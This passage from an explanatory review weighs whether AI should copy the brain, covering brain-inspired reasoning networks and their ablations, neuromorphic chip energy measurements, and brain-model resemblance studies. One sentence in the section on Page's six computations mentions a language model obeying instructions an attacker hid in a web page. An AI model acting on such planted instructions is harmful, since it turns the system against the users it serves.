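Hassabis and colleagues mostly make the claim in the top row, since they treat biology as a guide and think that only what works matters to an engineer. They make the stronger claim in the second row when they suggest that extra effort on a disappointing algorithm is likely to be worthwhile if the algorithm is central to the brain. That is a reasonable expectation, but it depends on the algorithm suiting silicon.

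Ishikawa's objection applies to the bottom row. A faithful copy of the brain would include its small working memory, slow learning and biased judgement, and Ishikawa calls the wish to make one an "anthropocentric trap". "Anthropocentric" here means treating the human way of doing something as the only or the best way. The warning is fair, but one of the examples is weak. Ishikawa contrasts a network that learned to classify photographs in 75 seconds with people, who take months or years, but a child learns much else in that time.

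### Copying what neuroscientists can measure

The other half of the objection is that brain-based models can copy only what people currently know about brains, so even a perfect brain would be a poor guide if we misunderstood it. What people know depends on their instruments. Electrodes detect spikes, and the usual brain scanners track changes in the blood. A model built from such data may reproduce the spikes correctly and still miss something important.

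Suppose a chemical spreads slowly through the brain and, over several hours, changes how fast synapses learn. A ten-minute recording of spikes would barely show its effect. A model without the chemical could match every recording and still be unable to learn the way the animal does. Ishikawa describes a similar problem with spiking neural networks, whose artificial units send brief pulses as neurons do. Their designers copy the pulses but currently neglect the variety of neurons, the computing inside dendrites, and the chemicals that adjust learning in particular types of cell.

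Feather and colleagues show that how well models seem to match the brain depends heavily on the choice of data. In one visual area of the monkey brain, the best models predict neural activity about 90 per cent as well as one animal's brain predicts another's. In part of the frontal cortex, the best models fall far short of that standard, so someone who had only the visual data might wrongly think that models could already predict activity across the brain almost that well.

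Behaviour can mislead researchers in the same way. Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments, predicts people's choices well. But Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models, given only information about the task, did about as well in one well-known experiment. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a model makes choices the way people do because its choices match theirs.

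All theories rely on current knowledge, but for brain-based theories this makes failures hard to interpret. When a machine that borrows an idea from the brain fails, the idea may be useless for machines, or the engineers may have left out a part that it needs. Zador and colleagues complain that AI researchers often rely on neuroscience that is decades old, which makes it more likely that they have left something out.

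Researchers can also copy a feature that is easy to see but doesn't matter. Turing's example was electricity, which both brains and digital computers use. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage planned a computer made of wheels and cards that could in principle have done the same computations as an electrical one, though more slowly. Turing concluded that the shared electricity was a very superficial similarity and recommended looking for "mathematical analogies of function".

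### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision, gave researchers a systematic way to follow this advice. He distinguished three levels at which they can explain an information-processing system. The computational level is the problem the system solves and why it matters. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery that carries it out.

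A simple example is the problem of working out a sound's direction from what reaches the ears. One procedure is to compare when the sound reaches each ear, a difference of less than a thousandth of a second. In an animal, the machinery includes neurons that respond when signals from the two ears arrive together. A robot could follow the same procedure with two microphones and an electronic clock. With twenty microphones, it might use a better procedure.

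Modelling at a more abstract level assumes less about the brain but narrows the search less. An engineer who copied the neurons would also copy their limits. Copying only the procedure would avoid those limits, but the procedure may suit animals with two ears better than it suits robots. Starting from the problem alone avoids both risks but gives the engineer much less help.

Hassabis and colleagues learn from the brain's goals and procedures and mostly ignore its physical machinery. They contrast this with neuromorphic hardware, chips that copy features of neurons such as brief pulses. Their approach avoids much of the criticism that modelling intelligence on the brain assumes the brain is optimal, but someone who studies only people may still choose problems that only people need to solve.

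### Page's six computations

Page tries to avoid this by asking what any system must compute in order to adapt and survive. The starting point was a rule of thumb for telling basic abilities from derived ones, which is to ask whether an amoeba could do the same thing. Page then kept only computations that met four criteria. Each had to be essential to survival, appear in widely separated lineages, rely on machinery that evolution has preserved, and not be a combination of others on the list. Six remained:

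- Arouse matches the energy a system uses to the demands on it.
- Orient selects the information that matters most.
- Valence rates things as good or bad for the system.
- Position keeps track of where the system and other things are.
- Boundary separates the system from everything else.
- Attune changes the system's responses with experience.

The list omits escaping from danger because its six items already cover what an animal has to do to escape, which is to judge the threat, locate it, pick a way out and find the energy to move. It also omits memory, because Page regards memory as part of Attune.

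The theory applies only to systems with something at stake. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it can fail to keep a room warm and still be a working thermostat. Page suggests that many faults in current AI occur because it lacks these computations. For example, a language model may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, which Page attributes to a missing Boundary. But Page accepts that such faults also have ordinary engineering explanations, so they are weak evidence for the theory.

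Page calls the proposal a working hypothesis, and nobody has tested it by building a machine. An adaptive system that lacked one of the six would refute it. So would a machine that engineers made adaptive by adding the six separately, because Page predicts that they work only as a coordinated set.

The biological evidence also has a weakness. Page argues that if a computation appears in lineages that could not have inherited it from a common ancestor, adaptation must require it. But amoebae, fish, insects and mammals all descend from single-celled organisms that had membranes and probably already moved towards food. The animals' nervous systems evolved along different lines, but the basic computations may all have come from those early organisms. In that case life on Earth is a single example, and we can't tell from it which features are necessary, just as we couldn't from a single brain.

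The categories are also very broad. Boundary includes both a cell's membrane and an elephant's ability to recognise itself in a mirror, so it is hard to find an organism without it. And since an amoeba supposedly has all six computations, they can't be enough for general intelligence. Page's theory assumes nothing about the quality of the human brain, but Page's claim that "no system can adapt without these six" still needs the same kind of evidence as a claim that thinking requires a cortex.

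### Birds and aeroplanes

Critics of NeuroAI often say that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and some engineers still do. They add that aircraft designers aren't trying to match birds, whereas many AI researchers are trying to match people. Anyone who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would benefit from studying birds.

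The historical point is correct, but the other one depends on what matching people means. A machine could get the same results as a person by a different method, just as a machine that flew through the forest might use rotors, which no bird has. But a model meant to explain human thinking has to work the way people do. Da Pelo and colleagues make this point by noting that an aeroplane's engines tell us very little about how a bird flies.

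The comparison between birds and aeroplanes proves that a natural design need not be the only one. Aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping, which people who had seen only birds might have thought necessary. But the comparison doesn't prove that there are also several very different ways to think. To show that, someone has to find or build a thinking system that works differently from a brain.

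Birds and aeroplanes also both stay up by pushing air downwards with their wings. Engineers have a theory of flight that applies to both, so they can tell that wings are essential to this kind of flight and feathers are not. Nobody yet has a theory of thinking good enough to identify which features of the brain are essential to thinking.

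## Has copying the brain produced better AI?

Engineers don't need a theory of thinking to test which features of the brain are worth copying. They can use ablations, which remove a feature from a system and measure how performance changes. Copying the brain has had mixed results so far. AI's oldest ideas came from the study of brains and are still in use, but several of the biggest later advances came from elsewhere. Most of the success of one celebrated brain-inspired design turned out not to depend on the feature its makers had emphasized.

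### What AI took from brains

The artificial neuron dates from 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as switches that fire when enough of their inputs are active. They showed that networks of these switches could carry out logical operations, but their units could not learn. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network that learned by changing its weights whenever it gave a wrong answer.

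Convolutional networks, which recognise images, were partly inspired by research on the cat's visual cortex. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found some cells there that responded to an edge in one place, and others that responded to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained a related network to read handwritten digits. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so it doesn't have to learn to detect an edge separately in each place. Synapses can't share weights like this, so even here engineers copied only part of the brain's design.

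Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, grew out of psychologists' theories of animal learning. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method in which the program predicts its future reward and corrects each prediction when the next one is higher or lower. The method later helped to explain the brain, when neuroscientists reported in 1997 that certain dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys signal much the same prediction error.

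Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, came from calculus. It works backwards from the error in the output, layer by layer, and calculates how much each weight contributed to that error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986. A brain would have trouble doing this, because signals cross most synapses in only one direction and no known mechanism carries exact corrections back through the same weights. Some neuroscientists suspect that brains do something roughly similar, but engineers adopted backpropagation because it worked.

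The transformer has an equally weak connection with biology. Its central operation, attention, is named after a human ability but came from work on machine translation. The transformer's designers valued attention largely because chips could do the arithmetic in parallel. Olin-Ammentorp accepts that many modern advances in AI have no clear biological parallel, although the networks they build on began as models of neurons.

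### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Sutton generalized from this history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power overtook these programs. Chess programs based on human strategy lost out to Deep Blue, which used massive search and beat the world champion in 1997. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the vocal tract. Sutton thought that search and learning were the two methods that kept improving as computing power grew.

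Sutton's lesson counts more against copying the contents of human thought than against copying the brain's machinery. He wanted researchers to build in only methods that let a system discover things for itself, and learning in a network of neuron-like units is one of those methods. In his account of computer vision, hand-designed edge detectors lost to networks with little built in beyond convolution, an idea that traces back to studies of the visual cortex.

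In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win without being better than its rivals, because it suits the available hardware and software. The main methods for neural networks existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were too slow at the huge number of multiplications involved. Progress came when researchers moved their networks to graphics chips, which were designed for video games and do many multiplications at once. In 2012 a convolutional network running on two of these chips won the best-known contest in image recognition by a wide margin. Olin-Ammentorp thinks language models succeeded for the same reason, because the standard training method works so well on parallel chips.

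Hooker's argument means that a good brain-inspired design may do badly on present chips. But the argument could also excuse any failure, so it needs a test on hardware that suits the design. Engineers have now built chips for networks that work more like neurons, and their results come later in this section. A fairer test of architecture alone runs the brain-inspired design and its rivals on the same chips.

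### A network with a slow part and a fast part

Such a test began in June 2025, when *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, described a small network for solving puzzles. The network, HRM, had 27 million weights and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees how a few coloured grids change and must apply the same change to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3 per cent on it, while OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, scored 34.5 per cent.

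Wang and colleagues justified the design with three facts about the brain. Its higher areas combine information over longer periods than its lower areas do. Slow electrical rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles per second accompany fast ones of 30 to 100. And many connections run backwards, which lets the brain refine a first impression. They intended a slow module to plan while a fast module works out the details. They acknowledge in a footnote that the two modules do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

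The model works on a puzzle in rounds. Each module keeps a state, a large set of numbers that it revises. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's state, and then the slow module updates once. This sequence runs twice in each round, and then the program reads an answer from the slow module's state. Both states carry over to the next round. Over the maximum of 16 rounds, the puzzle in effect passes through 384 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight.

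Many steps are useful in puzzles like Sudoku because filling in one cell rules out numbers in other cells, which settles further cells. A network that processes the puzzle once can make only a few of these deductions. During training, the program compares its answer with the correct one after every round, not only at the end, and adjusts the weights each time.

Wang and colleagues also took a shortcut in training. Exact backpropagation would trace each error back through every update in a round, which requires storing them all. They traced it through only the last update of each module and treated everything earlier as fixed. They said this saved memory and was more like the brain, which is unlikely to keep a full record of its past activity and replay it backwards.

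### ARC Prize takes the model apart

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI contests, tested the model on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32 per cent, and then varied its parts. It published the results in August 2025 as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. In the most telling experiment, it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of the original, even though nobody had tuned it for the task. With only one round, the two did equally well. The two-module version's extra computation may explain some of the remaining gap.

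Repeated refinement mattered far more. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with 16 rounds but limited to one when solving puzzles still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one, so training the model to refine its answers also improved its first answers.

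*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) reported a similar result: performance stayed about the same when the slow module was removed and the number of layers in the fast one was doubled. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared the model with several others on very hard Sudokus. Two transformers that repeatedly revised a single state did about as well as the original, and one of them solved slightly more puzzles. The networks that didn't revise their work had more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong.

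Rodrigues and Kang also tested whether the modules did what their names suggest. They replaced one module's state with the state from a different puzzle to see how the answer changed. In Sudoku, the partial solution was mainly in the slow state. In mazes, swapping the fast state from the fourth round onwards cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while swapping the slow state had little effect until the final round. The fast module therefore held most of the unfinished route, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the slow module plans and directs the fast one.

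The brain may still have contributed something, because refinement through feedback, the part that helped most, was one of the three facts about the brain that Wang and colleagues listed. But the Universal Transformer had put a similar loop around a transformer years earlier, and engineers didn't need neuroscience to think of checking an answer more than once.

### Dropping the biology

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, complained that the biological arguments made it very hard to tell why the model was designed as it was. In *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks* (2025), she rebuilt the model without those arguments. She explained in ordinary terms that one of its two states holds the current answer and the other holds the working. Keeping both is useful whether or not brains do the same, because a solver without the stored answer would have to reconstruct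 it from the working, and one without the working would have no record of how it reached the answer.

Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network with two layers, whereas HRM has two with four layers each. The same network updates both states, and it can distinguish the two jobs because its input includes the puzzle only when it is revising the working. On the hard Sudokus, accuracy rose from 55.0 to 87.4 per cent while the number of weights fell from 27 million to 5 million.

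Most of the improvement seems to come from undoing the training shortcut. The mathematics behind the shortcut requires the states to have settled, so that another update would barely change them. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that the original model applied it after only four updates, when the states were still changing a good deal. TRM runs 21 updates per round and traces errors back through the last seven, a complete cycle of working and answering. When she restored the shortcut and kept her other changes, accuracy dropped to 56.5 per cent, close to the original model's. So the shortcut, which Wang and colleagues had chosen partly to save memory and defended as more brain-like, was reducing their model's accuracy.

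Part of the rise from 55.0 to 87.4 per cent came from replacing attention with a simpler way of mixing information between cells. This suits a small grid of fixed size, but the version that used it solved no mazes. With attention, TRM still clearly improved on HRM, solving 74.7 per cent of the Sudokus compared with 55.0, and 85.3 per cent of the mazes compared with 74.5.

Accuracy fell to 71.9 per cent when Jolicoeur-Martineau also removed the second state, and using more than two states lowered it too. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) found a smaller effect in a related model, which scored 51.1 per cent with one state and 60.0 with two. The gain appeared only when the states had different roles, with one receiving the puzzle at each update and the other not. Two states treated identically scored 52.1. These results conflict with the finding that single-state transformers match HRM. Different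 training methods may explain the conflict, since a second state may help little if the model hasn't been trained to use it.

### One state at many speeds

The next simplification did remove the second state, but it brought back slow and fast updating in another form. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, call their design STRM. It has one state made of 512 numbers for each cell of the puzzle, and one rule for updating them. After each step, every number moves part of the way from its old value towards the network's new output:

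new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × new output

The rate a differs from one number to the next. At a rate of 1, the number copies the latest output. At the slowest rate, 1/49, it moves a forty-ninth of the way toward that output each step, so after 30 steps more than half of its old value remains. The program reads its answer only from the slower half of the numbers, so a change in the fast half can affect the answer only if it lasts long enough to change the slow half.

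Glass and colleagues think this works by making memorisation harder. A network trained on 1,000 Sudokus can solve nearly all of them without learning a method that works on new ones. Without averaging, their model solved over 99 per cent of the training puzzles but only 55.0 per cent of the new ones. Averaging every number at the same rate raised the share of new puzzles solved to 81.9 per cent, and using a range of rates raised it to 91.2 per cent.

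| Design | New Sudokus solved, per cent |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 |
| TRM | 87.4 |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 56.5 |
| TRM with separate slow and fast networks | 82.4 |
| TRM with one state | 71.9 |
| STRM | 91.2 |
| STRM without averaging | 55.0 |
| STRM with a single averaging rate | 81.9 |

The bottom three rows come from a slightly different training set-up, in which TRM reached 88.3 per cent at its best but fell to 77.3 per cent by the end of training. STRM's score hardly fell at all, so its main advantage may be stability. On mazes, the two models' best scores were about equal.

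In this case, the brain was a useful source of ideas but a poor guide to which of them mattered. Wang and colleagues started from the brain and arrived at a design that worked, but their explanation of why it worked was mostly wrong, and only ablations by other people showed this. The idea of slow and fast processing still had some value, since a range of speeds improved STRM by about 9 points over a single speed. It is debatable how much credit neuroscience deserves for that, because engineers had built networks that run at several speeds long before, and Glass and colleagues justify theirs as a defence against memorisation.

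These experiments don't show whether the brain needs its rhythms. They also used tiny networks that each learned one kind of puzzle, so a feature that didn't help there could still help a system that has to learn many things over a lifetime.

### What the ARC scores measured

The ARC-AGI scores that made HRM famous have since been surpassed. TRM raised the score on the first set of puzzles to 44.6 per cent, and STRM raised it to 50.0. But Jolicoeur-Martineau's table already included a system built on Grok-4, a language model from the company xAI, with a score of 79.6 per cent, and the leading models have since gone far beyond all of these. Only their size still sets the small models apart. The table lists Grok-4 as having 1.7 trillion weights, about 240,000 times as many as TRM.

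HRM and language models were not given quite the same task either. A language model can attempt an ARC puzzle it has never seen by using the examples in its input. HRM is given only the new grid and a code number for the puzzle, so it must first train on that puzzle's examples to learn what change the code stands for. ARC Prize found that HRM still scored 31 per cent when trained only on the examples from the test puzzles, compared with 41 per cent with the full training set, so most of its skill came from training on the particular puzzles it would be tested on.

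TRM inherited this arrangement. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public version of it in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, and its score fell from 40 per cent to zero when they gave it the wrong code numbers. Nearly 11 of its 40 points came from solving 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids rotated, and taking a vote among the answers. It reached 94 per cent of its final accuracy after the first of four steps, so refinement while solving did little on these puzzles. Refinement clearly helps with Sudokus, where STRM improved from 85.1 to 96.7 per cent when Glass and colleagues let it run for 64 rounds instead of 8. One step may be enough when a network has already learned the rule, whereas a Sudoku still requires a long chain of deductions.

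### How spikes save energy

Neuromorphic chips copy the brain at a lower level than HRM did. They run spiking neural networks, in which each unit keeps a running total, like the voltage of a neuron. At each time step, the unit adds to this total the weights of the connections that just delivered a spike. If the total passes a threshold, the unit sends a spike and lowers its total, and otherwise it sends nothing.

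This can save energy in three ways. There is nothing to calculate where no spike arrives, so a mostly silent network does little work. A spike always has the value 1, so the chip only has to add the weight, whereas an ordinary network must multiply the weight by an incoming number, which takes more energy. Each core of a neuromorphic chip also keeps its weights in its own memory, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, so they don't have to travel far. Intel's Loihi 2, the chip used in most of the recent measurements, works this way.

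The drawback is that a single spike carries very little information. To send a value between 0 and 5, a unit might send that many spikes over five time steps. An ordinary network can send the same value at once as a 3-bit number. The spiking network has to repeat its additions, and it may have to fetch the same weight from memory each time a spike arrives.

Training is also awkward because, as Ishikawa notes, each example has to run over many time steps and training must then work back through all of them. Many engineers avoid this by training an ordinary network and then converting it into a spiking one, which copies the brain's signals but none of its ways of learning.

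### Measurements on real chips

The most impressive recent result is in detecting machine faults by sound. In *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026), a network on the Loihi 2 chip was tested on detecting abnormal sounds in recordings of toy cars, and it beat the benchmark's standard model on all three measures of accuracy. The chip used 126 times less dynamic energy per recording than an Nvidia V100S graphics chip and 474 times less than an ordinary processor.

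Dynamic energy is the extra energy a chip uses when it is working, on top of what it uses while idle. The 16-chip Loihi system in the experiment drew about 16 watts when idle and only about 0.15 watts more when working. Counting all of that power, the system used roughly half as much energy as the graphics chip. However, the network would have fitted on one Loihi chip, which the study estimated would draw 1.93 watts. That setup would have used about 17 times less energy than the graphics chip. Both savings are real, but much smaller than the factor of 126. The V100S also belongs to a family of chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017, so a newer graphics chip would probably have done better.

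Other measurements show trade-offs between energy, speed and accuracy.

- In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025), the spiking version of a robot's controller scored about 20 times better than the graphics chip when energy and delay were multiplied together. Because it was also faster, its saving in energy alone was smaller than that. It steered less accurately, with errors about 8 centimetres and 8.5 degrees larger on random movements.
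- *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) ran matching versions of a method that describes an image with as few features as possible. Loihi 2 used much less dynamic energy in every comparison, and the graphics chip was faster.
- In *All On-Board* (2026), a Loihi 2 chip learned by trial and error to balance a simulated pole on a cart, with both the learning and the simulation running on the chip. It succeeded less often than an ordinary processor but needed only 51 per cent as much time for each successful learner. A graphics chip used about a thousand times more energy, but it was running different software with different arithmetic, so this isn't a fair comparison of the hardware.

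These are all small jobs that arrive one at a time, the kind least suited to a graphics chip. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) found that an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots, used up to 20 times less energy per input when it processed inputs in batches. Testing the Jetson on one input at a time can therefore make Loihi 2 look up to 20 times more efficient by comparison than testing the Jetson on full batches would. Which test is fairer depends on whether the job allows batching.

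The results support the claim that a neuromorphic chip can be more energy-efficient than the alternatives in a device that must listen or steer continuously on a small battery, though often with some loss of speed or accuracy. None of these measurements involves a large language model. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026) is positive about the hardware but reports that few people outside research have adopted it.

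### When moving data cancels the saving

Many published claims that spiking networks save energy rest on calculation, not measurement. Researchers count the additions and multiplications, assign an energy to each, and report a large saving, but they leave out the energy used to move data to and from memory. *STEP* (2025), a set of tests for spiking transformers, includes it. It assigns 0.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to an addition, 4.6 to a multiplication followed by an addition, and 3.12 to moving one bit to or from memory. Fetching one 8-bit weight therefore takes about 25 picojoules, far more than either arithmetic operation. Spiking transformers used slightly less energy for arithmetic than ordinary transformers that used numbers only a few bits long, but more energy overall when memory was included.

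In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) worked out when spiking networks save energy. They compared each spiking network with an ordinary network that had the same layout and weights and could send the same range of values. They assumed that both ran on the same kind of hypothetical chip, with memory beside the arithmetic, so that neither gained from better hardware.

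With five time steps, the spiking twin saved energy only if its connections carried spikes less than 5.7 per cent of the time. This is mostly because of the energy used to send signals. Each spike travels as a separate message with its own address, which takes about 3 picojoules to send. At a spike rate of 5.7 per cent, a connection carries an average of 0.285 spikes over five steps, which takes about 0.86 picojoules. The ordinary twin sends its numbers in a steady stream at about 0.25 picojoules per bit, so a 3-bit number takes 0.75 picojoules. The spiking twin's arithmetic uses less energy, which makes up the small difference. At a spike rate of 10 per cent, which Yan and colleagues regard as typical of well-known designs, sending the spikes would take twice as much energy as sending the number.

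They then looked at how often spikes occurred in networks that classify photographs. On a simple set of images with three time steps, the spiking network was 1 per cent ahead of its twin. With five steps, both networks gained the same amount of accuracy, but the spiking network needed 41 per cent more energy than its twin. On a harder set, the spiking network was behind at every number of steps they tried.

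This result comes from a model of a chip rather than a measurement, and it depends on the chip's design. The spiking version of the network does better if the chip stores each weight locally through all the time steps, which avoids fetching it again, and worse if routes across the chip are longer. The result therefore doesn't contradict the measurements on Loihi 2, which compared it with a general-purpose graphics chip. It suggests that much of Loihi's advantage may come from having memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, which an ordinary network could use too.

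*Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) describes a way of using spikes in language models and, even after counting data movement, calculates energy savings of up to 78.5 per cent for a model with 2.7 billion weights. The calculation assumes that the weights come from fast memory on the chip. At 4 bits each, they would fill 1.35 gigabytes, 27 times the size of the H100's main cache, so on present hardware most of them would have to come from further away. The assumption could hold if the weights were spread over enough chips, but then the spikes would have to travel between chips.

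Olin-Ammentorp thinks the field has been copying the wrong features of the brain. Chip companies are working hard on more efficient multiplication, and a small research field is unlikely to beat them at it. He recommends that the field focus instead on cheap, dense memory combined with computation, and on machines that keep learning after they leave the data centre. The comparison of brains with machines supports him, because the brain's lead is largest in storage and learning.

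### Living neurons on chips

A few laboratories have gone further and used living neurons. In 2022 Brett Kagan and his colleagues at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, reported growing about 800,000 human or mouse brain cells on a grid of electrodes and connecting them to a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses told the cells where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the bat. The cells received a predictable pulse when the bat hit the ball and random noise when it missed. Rallies grew longer within five minutes of play, while cells that received no such feedback did not improve.

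The rallies were still short, and a few lines of ordinary code can play Pong perfectly. Speed of learning is the more interesting comparison. The same group later gave several standard reinforcement-learning programs about as much play as the cells had, and the cells did better. This fits the brain's general advantage in learning from little experience, but the test used only one very simple game, and the result depends on how the experimenters presented the game to each learner.

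Energy comparisons would be hard to interpret. The cells use very little energy, but they need an incubator to keep them warm and supplied with nutrients, and electronics to read and stimulate them. A trained dish of cells also can't be copied, so a company that trained one to play Pong would have to grow and train the next one from the beginning.

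## Do capable AI systems come to resemble the brain anyway?

Engineers who aren't trying to copy the brain may still build something like it. If systems with different substrates and architectures learn from the same world and arrive at the same solutions, those solutions probably depend more on the problem than on the accidents of human evolution. A feature of the brain that kept appearing in machines would be a good candidate for a requirement of intelligence. That would weaken the charge that brain-based theories are biased, though the charge would grow stronger if machines became less like brains as they improved. Machines allow a wider test than birds and mammals, which seem to have evolved similar circuits separately but all have brains made of neurons.

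### How researchers measure resemblance

Researchers most often compare a model with a brain by fitting the model's internal activity to recordings from neurons. They show an animal pictures and record how strongly each neuron responds. They then give the same pictures to a network, look for a weighted sum of its units' outputs that reproduces a neuron's responses, and test those weights on new pictures. A score of 50 per cent means the weighted sum accounts for half of the variation in the responses. No model is likely to reach 100 per cent, partly because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same picture. Feather and colleagues therefore want researchers to correct scores for this noise.

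Another method compares which items each system represents as similar. For every pair of pictures, researchers calculate how alike the neurons' responses are, then do the same for the network's units. The score is high if both systems place a dog close to a wolf and far from a van, and agree on most other pairs. This method needs no fitting and can compare a network that processes pictures with one that processes text.

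Researchers also compare the mistakes that people and networks make. Suppose a person and a network each label 90 out of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 81 pictures and both be wrong on about one, so they would agree on about 82. If they share six of their ten mistakes, they agree on 92. The usual score divides the extra agreement by the most extra agreement possible, which here gives (92 − 82)/(100 − 82), or about 0.56. The score is 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for identical ones.

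Two systems can look alike on such measures and still work differently. Suppose every duck in a set of photographs is on water and every cow is on grass. A monkey's neuron responds to the animal's shape, with 20 spikes for a duck and 2 for a cow. A unit in the network responds only to the background, with an output of 1 for water and 0 for grass. Multiplying the unit's output by 18 and adding 2 predicts the neuron's response perfectly. Both systems also group the ducks together and the cows together, and both give the right answers. Only a picture such as a duck on grass would reveal the difference.

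### The early results from vision

The first strong evidence of convergence came in 2013, a year after a convolutional network won the main contest in image recognition. Daniel Yamins and his colleagues compared networks with neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. Networks trained only to name objects predicted the neurons' responses better than a network trained directly to predict them. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recall in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this raised great hopes that engineers might discover how biological vision works simply by continuing to improve object recognition.

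For several years, evidence suggested that artificial networks became more like the brain as they became more capable. More accurate networks better predicted the activity of neurons, and their mistakes were more like people's. But these early networks were convolutional, a design engineers had partly taken from the visual cortex, so some of the resemblance was there from the start. Later studies also found that networks trained without object labels could match the activity of neurons, which made it less clear that learning to name objects caused the resemblance.

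### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and three colleagues made the much broader claim that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph of a cat and a sentence about one are like two shadows of the same animal, so a network that learns enough from either should represent cats in a similar way. They also argued that the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer solutions work for all of them, and that larger networks are more likely to find those solutions.

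Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They then compared image networks with language models, using about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the ten others that an image network treated as most similar, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model treated as most similar. The lists from better language models overlapped more with those from the image networks. Even the highest score was only about 0.16, or between one and two shared items out of ten, though chance would give about 0.01. They left open how much of the remaining difference between the lists was noise.

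Gröger, Wen and Brbić later narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the networks still matched in which items they placed close together.

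AI systems may come to resemble one another without coming to resemble brains. Feather and colleagues point out that brains and computers work under very different constraints, though they treat it as an open question which biological constraints matter. A brain has to limit how often its neurons fire, for example, so it may settle on a representation that would have no advantage in a data centre.

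### Better at photographs, less like a monkey

Linsley and colleagues tested whether networks kept becoming more brain-like as they reached human accuracy. On all three benchmarks they used, the resemblance grew at first and then levelled off or fell.

Their first benchmark was Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that includes the recordings Yamins had used. As networks got better at labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, they also got better at predicting the responses of the monkey's neurons, until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy. The best networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks explained less.

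The second benchmark used recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of the same picture. Linsley and colleagues compared the recordings with hundreds of networks from a public library, including convolutional networks, transformers and mixtures of the two. Five people had also labelled most of the same ImageNet photographs as the networks. About 30 per cent of the networks (111) matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. Yet one of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, resembled the monkey's brain no more than MobileNetV3 from 2019 did.

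For the third benchmark, people played a game in which they taught a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the most useful parts of each picture. Linsley and colleagues calculated which pixels most affected each network's decision. The network that matched people best accounted for about half of the variation in what they highlighted, and more accurate networks matched much less closely. Those networks relied more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks.

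No single design choice, including the switch from convolutional networks to transformers, explains the decline on its own. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training data tended to match the neurons better. Among the more accurate ones, neither architecture, number of weights nor type of training data explained which networks matched best.

The best models already predict the Brain-Score recordings nearly as well as another monkey's brain does. That could explain why scores level off, but not why they fall for better networks.

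A more serious objection is that the networks and the monkeys were not solving the same problem. A network that labels still photographs from the internet can label more accurately by learning that a certain watermark usually appears with a certain object. A monkey has no such shortcut and has to recognise things as it moves among them. The results show that very accurate labelling doesn't require the brain's methods, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if a machine had to do everything that a monkey's vision does. Linsley and colleagues recommend training networks on moving scenes that resemble an infant's experience, although earlier, smaller attempts had mixed results.

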